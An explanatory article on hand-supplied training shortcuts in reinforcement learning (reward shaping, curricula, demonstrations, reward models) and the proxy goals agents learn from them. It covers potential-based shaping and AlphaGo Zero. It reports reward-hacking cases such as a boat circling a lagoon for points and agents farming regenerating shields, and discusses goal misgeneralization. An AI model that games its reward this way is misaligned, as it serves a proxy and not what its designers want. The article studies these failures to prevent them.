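# Hand-supplied shortcuts in training and the proxy goals agents learn from them

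## Why learners are given shortcuts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. It works only if the agent comes across some reward early enough to learn from it, and on many tasks that does not happen. For example, a robot arm that must reach for a part, grasp it and set it in place may earn nothing until the part is in its slot. Designers therefore give small rewards for intermediate steps, show the agent how a person does the task, start it on easier versions, write rules of thumb into its program, or train a second network to estimate its progress. These hand-supplied shortcuts often determine whether the agent learns anything at all. A well-known side effect is that the agent may end up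 pursuing the intermediate step instead of its designers' goal.

### States, rewards and goals

At each step the agent is in some state (its situation, as far as the task is concerned) and chooses an action. The action leads to a new state and a reward, a single number that is often zero. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

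G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the twentieth step adds about 0.83 to the return. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets the discount as a fixed probability of 1 − γ, here one per cent, that the agent falls at each step into a state where it never receives a reward again.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to each action available in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows that policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), like most of the literature, defines an optimal policy as one that maximises the expected return, so whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward being used.

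It helps to distinguish the true objective, the training reward, and the goal the trained agent actually pursues. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down, and the training reward is the number the agent receives. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) has separate symbols for these two, one for the true reward and one for the designed reward.

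The reward may already fail to match the true objective. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. They proved that a reward computed from the agent's latest experience can express a set of preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns how a preference between two futures strengthens or weakens when both are delayed by one step. A faithful reward therefore exists for a large class of objectives, but the designers may not have found it.

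The agent's goal is a further step removed, because a training algorithm selects networks by their performance and does not write a goal into them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle although nothing inside the cap represents or seeks that result. A trained network could likewise be a collection of reflexes that only looks purposeful. The objective its behaviour appears to serve, which they call the behavioural objective, is often the useful one for predicting what the network will do in a new setting.

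### The corridor

An agent in a corridor of 20 steps has two actions at each step, one that leads on and one that ends the episode. The reward is 1 at the far end and 0 everywhere else. An untrained agent in effect chooses at random, so it reaches the end with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. An episode that ends at step 19 returns the same zero as one that ends at step 1, so nothing in the reward moves the policy towards the attempt that nearly worked.

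Now put a key at step 10 and pay a bonus for picking it up. The agent finds the key about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes. Training reinforces the ten actions that led there until the agent reaches the key almost every time, and the search for the remaining ten steps takes about 1,024 episodes again. Two searches of 1,024 have replaced one of 1,048,576, which cuts the total by a factor of 512. Bonuses every five steps would leave four searches of 32 episodes each. (These figures count only the search. Learning from each success takes episodes too.)

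Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tested a standard method on a corridor of this type, the "blind cliff walk", and found that its training time grew exponentially with the corridor's length. They mainly studied Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores chambers for keys and treasure. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, go down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances of the parts, and random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

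Rewards can be hard to learn from for reasons other than rarity. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists two. A delayed reward makes it hard to tell which of many earlier actions earned it, and a coarse reward scores a whole attempt without showing which decisions in it were good.

The corridor argument is limited, however, because the exponential comes from blind search rather than from rare reward itself. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid of N by N cells in which the agent drops one row per step while moving left or right, and a chest lies in the bottom right corner. The agent reaches the chest only if it moves right at every step. An agent that acts at random needs about 2ᴺ episodes to reach it, but one that remembers what each action does in each cell, and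 assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has looked, learns the best policy within N episodes. Likewise, an agent in the corridor that never repeated an action that had ended an earlier episode would fail ten times on average before getting through.

The reward does not contain that rule, though, because every failure scores zero. Somebody has to build the rule in, or the agent has to acquire it elsewhere. Osband and colleagues also note that the quickest rule for their grid is specific to the grid, and that optimistic methods of this kind were hard to scale to problems of practical size. Better exploration can reduce the need for shortcuts, but people disagree about how much.

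### The kinds of shortcut

The bonus for the key makes the reward a shaped reward, which is a task reward plus extra reward for intermediate progress. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the extra reward, but its designers still judge it by R alone. In the standard example, which Bahrpeyma recounts, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle in 1998 to ride to a goal, with a bonus for progress along the way.

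When an agent learns from demonstrations, a person finds the reward first. In 2018 work discussed by Salimans and Chen, Aytar and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge to reach the same game states as a player in a YouTube video. The agent scored 41,098 points, far more than earlier agents that relied on exploration bonuses for unfamiliar states.

A curriculum puts easy versions of a task before hard ones. Salimans and Chen built one from a single recorded game. They first placed the agent right in front of the key, one jump from success. Whenever at least a fifth of the agent's parallel copies did about as well as the recording from a given point, they moved the start back a little, first to halfway up the ladder, then to the near side of the skull, until the agent was playing from the beginning. In the cliff walk, this cut training time from exponential to quadratic in the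 length of the walk. On the full game, the agent scored 74,500 after some 50 billion frames of training, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

The agent had learned a rather narrow skill. When the experimenters made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. Human players also do worse when this happens, but the experimenters report informally that their scores fall less.

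Built-in rules of thumb are knowledge that engineers put into a program themselves. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* contrasts IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and the original AlphaGo, each tailored to one game, with DeepMind's later AlphaZero, a single algorithm that mastered Go, chess and shogi. Even AlphaZero started with the rules of each game, so these programs differ in how much knowledge was built in.

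The last kind is a learned judge, or reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements to predict how good an outcome or a step is. Developers of language models use reward models to grade whole replies, but they can also grade single steps. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner discussed a scheme in which the agent receives two rewards at every step. One reflects the outcome so far and is often zero for intermediate plans. The other is a proxy for how much sense humans think the action makes in the long term.

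Not all of these shortcuts change the reward. A step bonus adds to it and a reward model may replace it, but Salimans and Chen's curriculum kept the game's score as the reward and changed only where the agent started.

### Two routes to a proxy goal

A proxy goal is a goal that matched the true objective in training but differs from it. An agent can learn one because its designers reward the wrong thing. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus for progress repeatedly instead of going to the goal. The agent had learned its reward well, but the bonus was flawed. Scoring well on a proxy reward (a training reward that can differ from the true objective) but badly on the objective itself is usually called reward hacking.

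An agent may also learn a proxy goal even when its reward is correct. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where all the doors in training happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, so more training on such mazes cannot distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The thought experiment shows that the training reward does not determine which of the two goals the agent learns, but it provides no evidence of how often real agents go wrong in this way.

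Researchers call these two faults outer and inner misalignment. On AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described outer alignment as matching the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to what people want, and inner alignment as matching the model's eventual objective to the loss function. A designer who found the bicycle circling could fix the bonus. The door reward is already correct, so the fix has to come from more varied mazes or from a training method that happens to favour learning to seek doors over learning to seek red things.

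Shortcuts can lead to proxy goals in either way. A large enough bonus for keys makes the reward itself wrong. A curriculum doesn't change the reward, but if the key is on the way to the exit in every lesson, "get the key" and "get out" coincide throughout training, as doors and redness did.

### Mazes and description length

Which proxy goal an agent learns may depend on how compactly it can represent each one. The description length of a policy or a goal is the number of bits needed to specify it. Suppose the way through a maze passes 10,000 junctions with two branches each. A list of the correct turns takes one bit per junction, or 10,000 bits in all, and is useless in any other maze. A program that searches any maze for a path might take 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits, however many mazes it has to solve. Hubinger and colleagues use this contrast to argue that a training method with a strong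 enough bias toward short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even if it trained on only one maze. The solver would be slower than the list, because it has to search for the path instead of reading it off.

Some policies can't be compressed into a short rule. Suppose the designer of the corridor tosses a coin at each step to decide which of the two actions leads on. The right policy is then a record of 20 tosses, which takes 20 bits and can't be shortened by any general rule. If the same action is right every time, one brief rule covers a corridor of any length. Benchmark designers know this. For example, *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses the grid with the treasure and randomises which action moves right in each cell, because otherwise an agent could succeed by repeating a single action.

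The same trade-off applies to subgoals. An agent whose only goal is to reach the exit still needs a key whenever a locked door is in the way. It might have a stored drive to collect keys, which is a proxy. It might instead store a list of useful subgoals and when each one is useful, but that list grows with the variety of situations. Or it might use a world model (its internal representation of how its surroundings work) to work out on the spot that this door needs that key. This keeps the goal short, but the world model adds bits to the agent's description, and working out subgoals takes time at every decision. Can an agent without proxies have a short description, or must it store every useful subgoal or work each one out as it acts?

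Whether simple rules are enough probably depends on the task. Hubinger and colleagues observe that they are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, where an agent has no need to work anything out. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a forum post, considers the opposite extreme. It argues that if training is varied enough and keeps producing situations the agent has never seen, any fixed set of heuristics or proxies will fail in at least one of them. Real training may fall well short of this limiting case.

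### Four views

Researchers draw four conclusions about what to do. Some hold that designers can make shortcuts harmless, chiefly through potential-based shaping, which gives each state a score and computes the bonus as a difference in scores, leaving the best policy unchanged. Others would remove the shortcuts, and *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) emphasises learning from ordinary experience rather than from special training sets or human assistance. A third group would have the agent learn the objective from people, through demonstrations, comparisons or correction, so that nobody has to write it as a formula. A fourth group holds that learners form proxies whatever the reward, because training selects for behaviour and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. These include the goals of learned optimisers, which are networks that themselves search for actions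 serving a goal they represent.

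## The view that shortcuts can be made harmless

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles to collect its bonus for progress. One response to this kind of behavior is to keep the bonus but constrain its form. People who take this view accept that hard tasks need shortcuts. They regard the circling as a design fault with a known cause, and a 1999 theorem shows how to avoid it.

### Rewards that agents farmed

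*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes another case like the bicycle, involving a soccer robot. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players also score points by hitting targets along the course. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

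The dungeon game NetHack shows why designers use such rewards. The player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface, which is called Ascension. A program can easily detect Ascension, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for it would get no useful feedback. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

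Teams of agents can also exploit a hand-supplied shortcut. In one StarCraft II benchmark, a team earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some of those units can regenerate their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of killing the units.

In each case the agent was rewarded for something it could repeat without getting closer to the objective. Dharna and colleagues point out that designers can't always see this from the reward alone. A bonus for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to keep an agent on the path, unless the items reappear. The boat would probably not have circled forever on a course without the lagoon.

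### A loop in numbers

Imagine a straight track on which the agent can step forwards, step back or stand still. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the episode. The designers add a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and charge nothing for a step away, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent two steps from the goal can finish at once, which brings in two bonuses and the 10, or about 11.9 after discounting. It can also pace back and forth forever and collect a bonus on every second step:

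1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Pacing is worth more than four times as much as finishing, so an agent that learns this reward well will pace.

A smaller bonus would solve the problem on this track. If each step towards the goal earned less than about 0.2, the agent would get more reward from finishing than from pacing. But the limit depends on the reward for reaching the goal. If that reward were 1 instead of 10, the bonus would have to stay below about 0.02. Designers who rely on small bonuses therefore need to know a good deal about the task, including the loops an agent might find in it.

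### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. Their remedy is to give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

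F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a state with a higher score usually earns a bonus, and the move back brings a penalty of roughly the same size. Designers may choose almost any scoring function Φ, and the policies that are best for the task remain best under the shaped reward.

To see why, add up the extra reward over an episode. For three steps it is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

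The score of each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Over T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task continues forever and the scores stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

The argument also works from any state along the way. Q*(s, a) is the best expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. Shaping lowers it by Φ(s) for every action, so the action with the highest Q* stays the same.

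On the track, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal. Moving from two steps away to one step away now gives a reward of 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and stepping back again gives a reward of −0.98. The table gives the discounted totals for an agent that starts two steps from the goal.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 9.90 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
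| Paces back and forth forever | 0 | 50.25 | 2.00 |
| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The potential-based bonus totals 2 whatever the agent does, so only the task reward differs between the three behaviours. Bahrpeyma cautions against the stronger claim, which people sometimes make, that a loop earns no shaping reward. Each lap on the track earns about 0.04, but pacing gives the agent no advantage because every alternative earns the same total bonus in the end.

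Episodes that end need extra care, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer shrinks to zero and the agent can influence which state it ends in. Suppose a pit has a score of 5, the start and the goal both score 0, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. An agent that falls into the pit on its tenth step ends the episode with about 4.5 in shaping reward, which is more than it could get by reaching the goal. In 2017 Grześ fixed this by setting the score to zero whenever an episode ends. The step into the pit then cancels any shaping reward the agent gained on the way there.

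The theorem also has a converse. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added reward may produce worse policies unless the designers assume something further about the task. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless and doesn't count.) Some other bonuses are still harmless on particular tasks. For example, a plain bonus of 0.1 per step is not potential-based, but it leaves finishing as the best policy on the track when the goal is worth 10. When the goal is worth 1, the same bonus makes pacing the best policy. Potential-based shaping is the only form that is safe for designers who know nothing about how the environment works, and the OpenAI researchers who hadn't noticed the lagoon were roughly in that position.

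### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, in Q-learning, this kind of shaping is equivalent to something simpler. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

One learner receives the shaping reward and starts with zeros throughout its table. A second, given the same experience, receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. At each step, the first learner's correction contains the extra term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because that is its bonus. The second learner's correction contains the same term because its estimates are higher by Φ(s′) for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current state. The corrections are equal, so the two tables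 always differ by exactly Φ(s). If the agents choose actions by comparing the entries for a state, as they usually do, they behave identically.

On this reading, a potential is an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience later overwrites. For example, a constant potential of 10 subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward at every step, which has the same effect as starting every estimate at 10. This is a form of the optimism that let Osband and colleagues' agent find the treasure in its grid, because the agent still rates an untried action above one that has turned out worse than expected.

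The equivalence is a strong argument that this shortcut need not leave a lasting proxy, but it holds for agents that store their estimates in tables. Bahrpeyma notes that it doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks, where correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates.

### Bonuses that change or depend on the past

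The 1999 theorem assumed that Φ stays fixed, but designers often want to revise their guidance as the agent improves. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that they can, as long as each step uses the current score for the state the agent leaves and the updated score for the state it enters. The score used on entering a state then equals the score used on leaving it, so the terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma surveys methods that change Φ during training. Some take Φ from the agent's own value estimates as they improve. In a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko, a model that handles both images and text updates Φ from preferences between attempts.

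Such methods are easy to get wrong in practice. Many agents store their past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the program keeps the old score for the state the agent left and recomputes only the score for the state it entered, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recomputes both, each batch of experience has the correct form, but the agent faces a slightly different problem every time Φ changes. Researchers have also made mistakes in the theory. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting ordinary bonuses into potential-based ones, and in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues proved that it protects only the first action of an attempt.

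Intrinsic rewards are even harder to fit into this form. The learning program generates these bonuses itself, typically when the agent reaches unfamiliar states or sees something it failed to predict. The bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, so a score attached to single states can't express them. They can also distract the agent. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated maze became fixated on a screen that showed random images.

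Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to cover most intrinsic rewards. Their basic method gives the agent its intrinsic reward until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the whole amount, scaled up to offset the discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, a bonus of 1 received ten steps before the end leads to a subtraction of about 1.11. This leaves the best policy unchanged because, at any point in the episode, the final subtraction will cancel any bonus the agent has yet to earn, and the agent can no longer change the bonuses it has already received. Its next action therefore can't change the bonuses' net effect on its total reward. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions, which rules out rewards for "empowerment", the influence an agent will have over its future states. A more general version of the method lets designers subtract each bonus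 sooner, for example ten steps after giving it.

They tested these methods in a small grid world where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent received an intrinsic reward, or bonus, that was larger for positions it had visited less often in that episode. In the two harder of three settings, an agent without the bonus never learned the task. An agent with the ordinary bonus learned it but took about 60 steps per episode, since it could collect more reward by taking longer. When they subtracted each bonus ten steps later, the agent needed only 37 or 38 steps.

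The same experiment shows that a guarantee that the best policy is unchanged does not ensure that the agent will learn it. When the experimenters subtracted all the bonuses at the end, the agent failed to learn in both harder settings and used nearly all its 640 steps. The paper's explanation is that a run of positive bonuses followed by one large deduction can teach an agent that the last part of an episode is bad, even though that is where the goal is. With a variant that first subtracted the average bonus from each bonus, the same guarantee held and the agent did learn, although it settled at about 51 steps.

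Forbes and colleagues remark that a late deduction can help because it makes it hard for the agent to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run, so the agent keeps following the hint in the meantime. In the easiest of the three settings, the agent learned more slowly with the variant that includes the averaging step than with the ordinary bonus, possibly because it had learned to ignore the hint too soon. If this is right, the shortcut works only while the agent is mistaken about the bonus's long-run value. During that period the agent pursues a proxy, and the theorem ensures only that further learning can correct it.

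### Capped and neutralised bonuses

Exact cancellation has another drawback. In NetHack, for example, designers could make Ascension the task reward and use the game's score as the potential. An agent would then gain nothing from camping or from anything else short of Ascension, because it would receive the same total whether it died in the first room or twenty levels down. The potential would still provide hints by affecting early estimates, but unless those hints eventually led to an Ascension, the agent would have no lasting reason to prefer one failure to another.

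*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) offers a compromise. Its agents follow written instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" in a grid world, which rewards them only for completing the whole instruction. One network recognises when the agent has completed a simple subtask, such as going to the red ball. A second learns during training which subtasks tend to accompany success on which instructions. The agent receives a small bonus for each relevant subtask it completes.

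Two rules keep the agent from exploiting the bonuses. The first caps each subtask at one bonus per episode, so the agent gains nothing extra by walking to and from the red ball. The second subtracts the bonuses at the final step if the agent succeeds, so a successful agent that made detours for extra bonuses has wasted time and ends up with no more than the task reward.

Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues could have neutralised these as well, which would have preserved the best policy in theory, but every failure would then have returned zero and the agent might have learned more slowly. Their choice creates a new risk, because an agent with many bonuses in hand loses them by succeeding. The bonus λ therefore has to be small enough that even a failure with every possible bonus is worth less than the slowest success:

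λ < γᴴ r_H / n

Here H is the maximum length of an episode, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and n is the number of subtasks. One of their tasks allows 128 steps and has 36 subtasks, and the reward for success ranges from 2 to 20, depending on how quickly the agent succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus would have to be below about 0.015. Designers can use a larger bonus if they know more about the task, such as how many steps a good agent needs.

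The agents learned faster than unshaped ones in four of six groups of tasks. They gained nothing where the subtasks were about as hard to find as the whole task, and little where there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions and the agent rarely saw the same one twice. The experimenters ran each method only three times per group. They trained the first network on 15,000 pairs of positive and negative examples for each type of subtask, so the shortcut required a good deal of human or automated labelling.

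### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these methods protect the task reward, so they are only as good as that reward. In the boat race, the score was the task reward, so potential-based shaping would have left circling in the lagoon as the best policy. The approach needs an objective that someone has already specified correctly, such as Ascension in NetHack. It does not fix a learned reward model that rewards apparent progress instead of what people want.

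Even when the task reward is correct, the theorem applies only to agents that have finished learning. In a second experiment, Forbes and colleagues trained agents to walk along the edge of a cliff, where the shortest safe route takes 13 steps. After 5,000 episodes, several agents whose bonuses had the form the theorem covers still took longer routes on average than an agent that had received no bonus. The theorem also doesn't cover how neural networks behave when the reward shifts during training, which Bahrpeyma lists as an open problem.

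Defenders can reply that the theorem covers more than the best policy. Shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same constant, so it preserves the whole ranking. A policy that falls 1 short of the best possible shaped return also falls 1 short of the best possible return on the task. A partly trained agent therefore can't look good on the shaped reward while doing badly on the task, the way the pacing agent did with its plain bonus. It may still learn slowly or get stuck, but anyone who measures its full return will notice.

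A more awkward problem is finding a useful Φ. Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of each state under the best policy, which would be ideal. On the track, with a goal worth 10, the value is 10 at one step away and 9.9 at two steps away. If Φ equals these values, every step towards the goal earns a total of 0, and a step back from the nearer position earns about −0.2. An agent that looks only one step ahead will then behave perfectly. But anyone who knows these values has already solved the task, since the best action is the one that leads to the best combination of immediate reward and later value.

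Designers usually have to use a rough substitute, such as the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed, and Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from both. Straight-line distance works well in an open field, but in a maze it gives a high score to a dead end just across a wall from the exit, and the agent has to unlearn that score by experience. Counting subgoals requires a list of them, so the designers take on the storage problem that an agent without proxies would face.

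The defenders reply that Φ can be wrong without doing permanent harm. A poor potential only slows training, at least for a learner that explores enough to correct its first estimates, whereas a poor plain bonus can change what the agent ought to do. Designers can also have the program learn Φ during training, so nobody has to know its values in advance. This seems a good reply where the task reward is correct and the agent occasionally succeeds. It is weaker for a task like NetHack, where the learner might never reach the reward that would correct a bad guess.

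Finally, the guarantee applies only to the environment the agent trained in. In mazes where the key always lies on the way to the exit, seeking keys and seeking exits may both be best policies. The theorem preserves both, so it can't rule out goal misgeneralization. Defenders can fairly reply that removing the bonus wouldn't rule it out either, since the two goals would still coincide in those mazes.

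## The view that shortcuts should be removed

With potential-based shaping, designers still have to find a useful score for every state. Some researchers would rather not guide the agent at all. They would give it an outcome-only reward, which scores only the final result, and let it find the steps in between through computation. Their best evidence comes from board games, where DeepMind's programs grew stronger as the company removed human help.

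### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes the general case for this view from seventy years of AI research. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps in the short term, but progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Computing power looks fixed over the length of a research project, so adding human knowledge seems to be one of the only ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

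In 1997, a chess program that relied on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton says that the two approaches compete for researchers' time in practice, though they need not conflict, and that hand-built knowledge makes programs more complicated and less able to use extra computation. He also thinks the world is too complex for anyone to write down, so designers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. He wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". The hand-written part of such an agent would be short, though the learned part might be very long.

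The essay is a brief historical argument and contains no measurements. One of its examples is speech recognition, but modern speech recognisers learn from huge sets of recorded speech, much of which people had to transcribe. The lesson is therefore a stronger argument against rules of thumb that engineers write into a program than against examples that people supply.

### Abilities from a single reward

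Sutton and three colleagues proposed a bolder hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. It needs no separate objective for perception, memory or social skill, because minimising hunger in its environment already requires all three.

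They argue that even a trivial reward could have this effect in a rich enough world. An agent that earned 1 for every round pebble it collected might learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or found a pebble-collecting company. But it would use these abilities to pursue something its designers might not care about. The hypothesis concerns the abilities that reward can produce, and does not guarantee that any particular reward matches the true objective. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number is too limited a signal, and argued for rewards that keep several objectives separate.

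Silver and colleagues also allow reward before the final outcome. They say an agent can't learn from a long or endless stream of experience without intermediate feedback, which they count as part of the reward itself. A squirrel, for example, gets hungry several times a day. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Their claim that powerful learners will acquire general intelligence by learning from reward is a conjecture, and their main example of success so far is Go.

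### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

*Learning to Play* (2026) says that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn the game. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 used a policy network to suggest moves. This network first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. Engineers also supplied a few hand-designed features of the board. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, used a similar approach to beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

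In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without the human games and the hand-designed features. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it learned from self-play, starting with random moves. A single network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position. At each step, it adds a bonus to the average value found so far after each move, and picks the move with the highest total. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. The visit counts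 for the moves then give new probabilities, π, which usually favour stronger moves than p did.

At the end of the game the winner gets z = 1 and the loser z = −1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced, and the third penalizes large parameters. The reward arrives only at the end of the game, but the search, which replaces human experts as the source of good moves, gives the network a target for every move.

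AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. To find out whether human games would have helped, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network started stronger and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

The next program, AlphaZero, was also built without help specific to Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero had got eight training positions from every one it played. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forwards. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) left the symmetries out and used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), training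 a separate network for each. The table shows the results of 100-game matches.

| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won–drawn–lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master, which used human games and features | 89–0–11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60–0–40 |
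| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90–2–8 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program full of hand-tuned rules, after only four hours of training. But 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel, and a single chip would have needed about five years to do the full nine hours of chess training. Sutton recommends using computation in this way in place of expertise.

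Silver and colleagues thought that some of Stockfish's techniques would probably have made AlphaZero stronger, but left them out to study pure self-play, so the match did not show that those techniques were worthless. In 2020, Stockfish's developers combined the two approaches by adding a neural network to evaluate positions and keeping their hand-tuned search.

### A curriculum that nobody wrote

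A game of Go is a much longer task than the corridor, yet AlphaGo Zero earned rewards from its first game because it played against itself. Both sides started out playing randomly, so they were evenly matched, and one of them had to win each game.

The opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner, because it is the same network, so the results stay informative. Each result carries one bit of information if a player wins half its games, but only about 0.011 bits on average if it wins one in a thousand. A beginner that played only against Lee Sedol would receive a reward of −1 whatever it did, and would learn as little as the agent in the corridor learns from rewards of zero.

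Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher. Each round of training makes the network slightly stronger, which improves the games it learns from next. The program learned some things in a different order than a human teacher would choose. For example, it understood "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

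After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on greedily capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence, and after 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once. Capturing stones is a natural proxy for winning at Go, and the agent seems to have learned it without any bonus for captures and later stopped relying on it, probably because its opponent had learned to exploit greedy play. Self-play can provide this correction only in competitive tasks, and neither finding a diamond in Minecraft nor solving a set of equations involves an opponent of equal skill.

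### What the player stores and what it works out

AlphaGo Zero has a short objective, and nobody gave it a list of subgoals. Its network still stores evaluations of moves and positions in millions of learned numbers, and the program works out the rest by searching during play.

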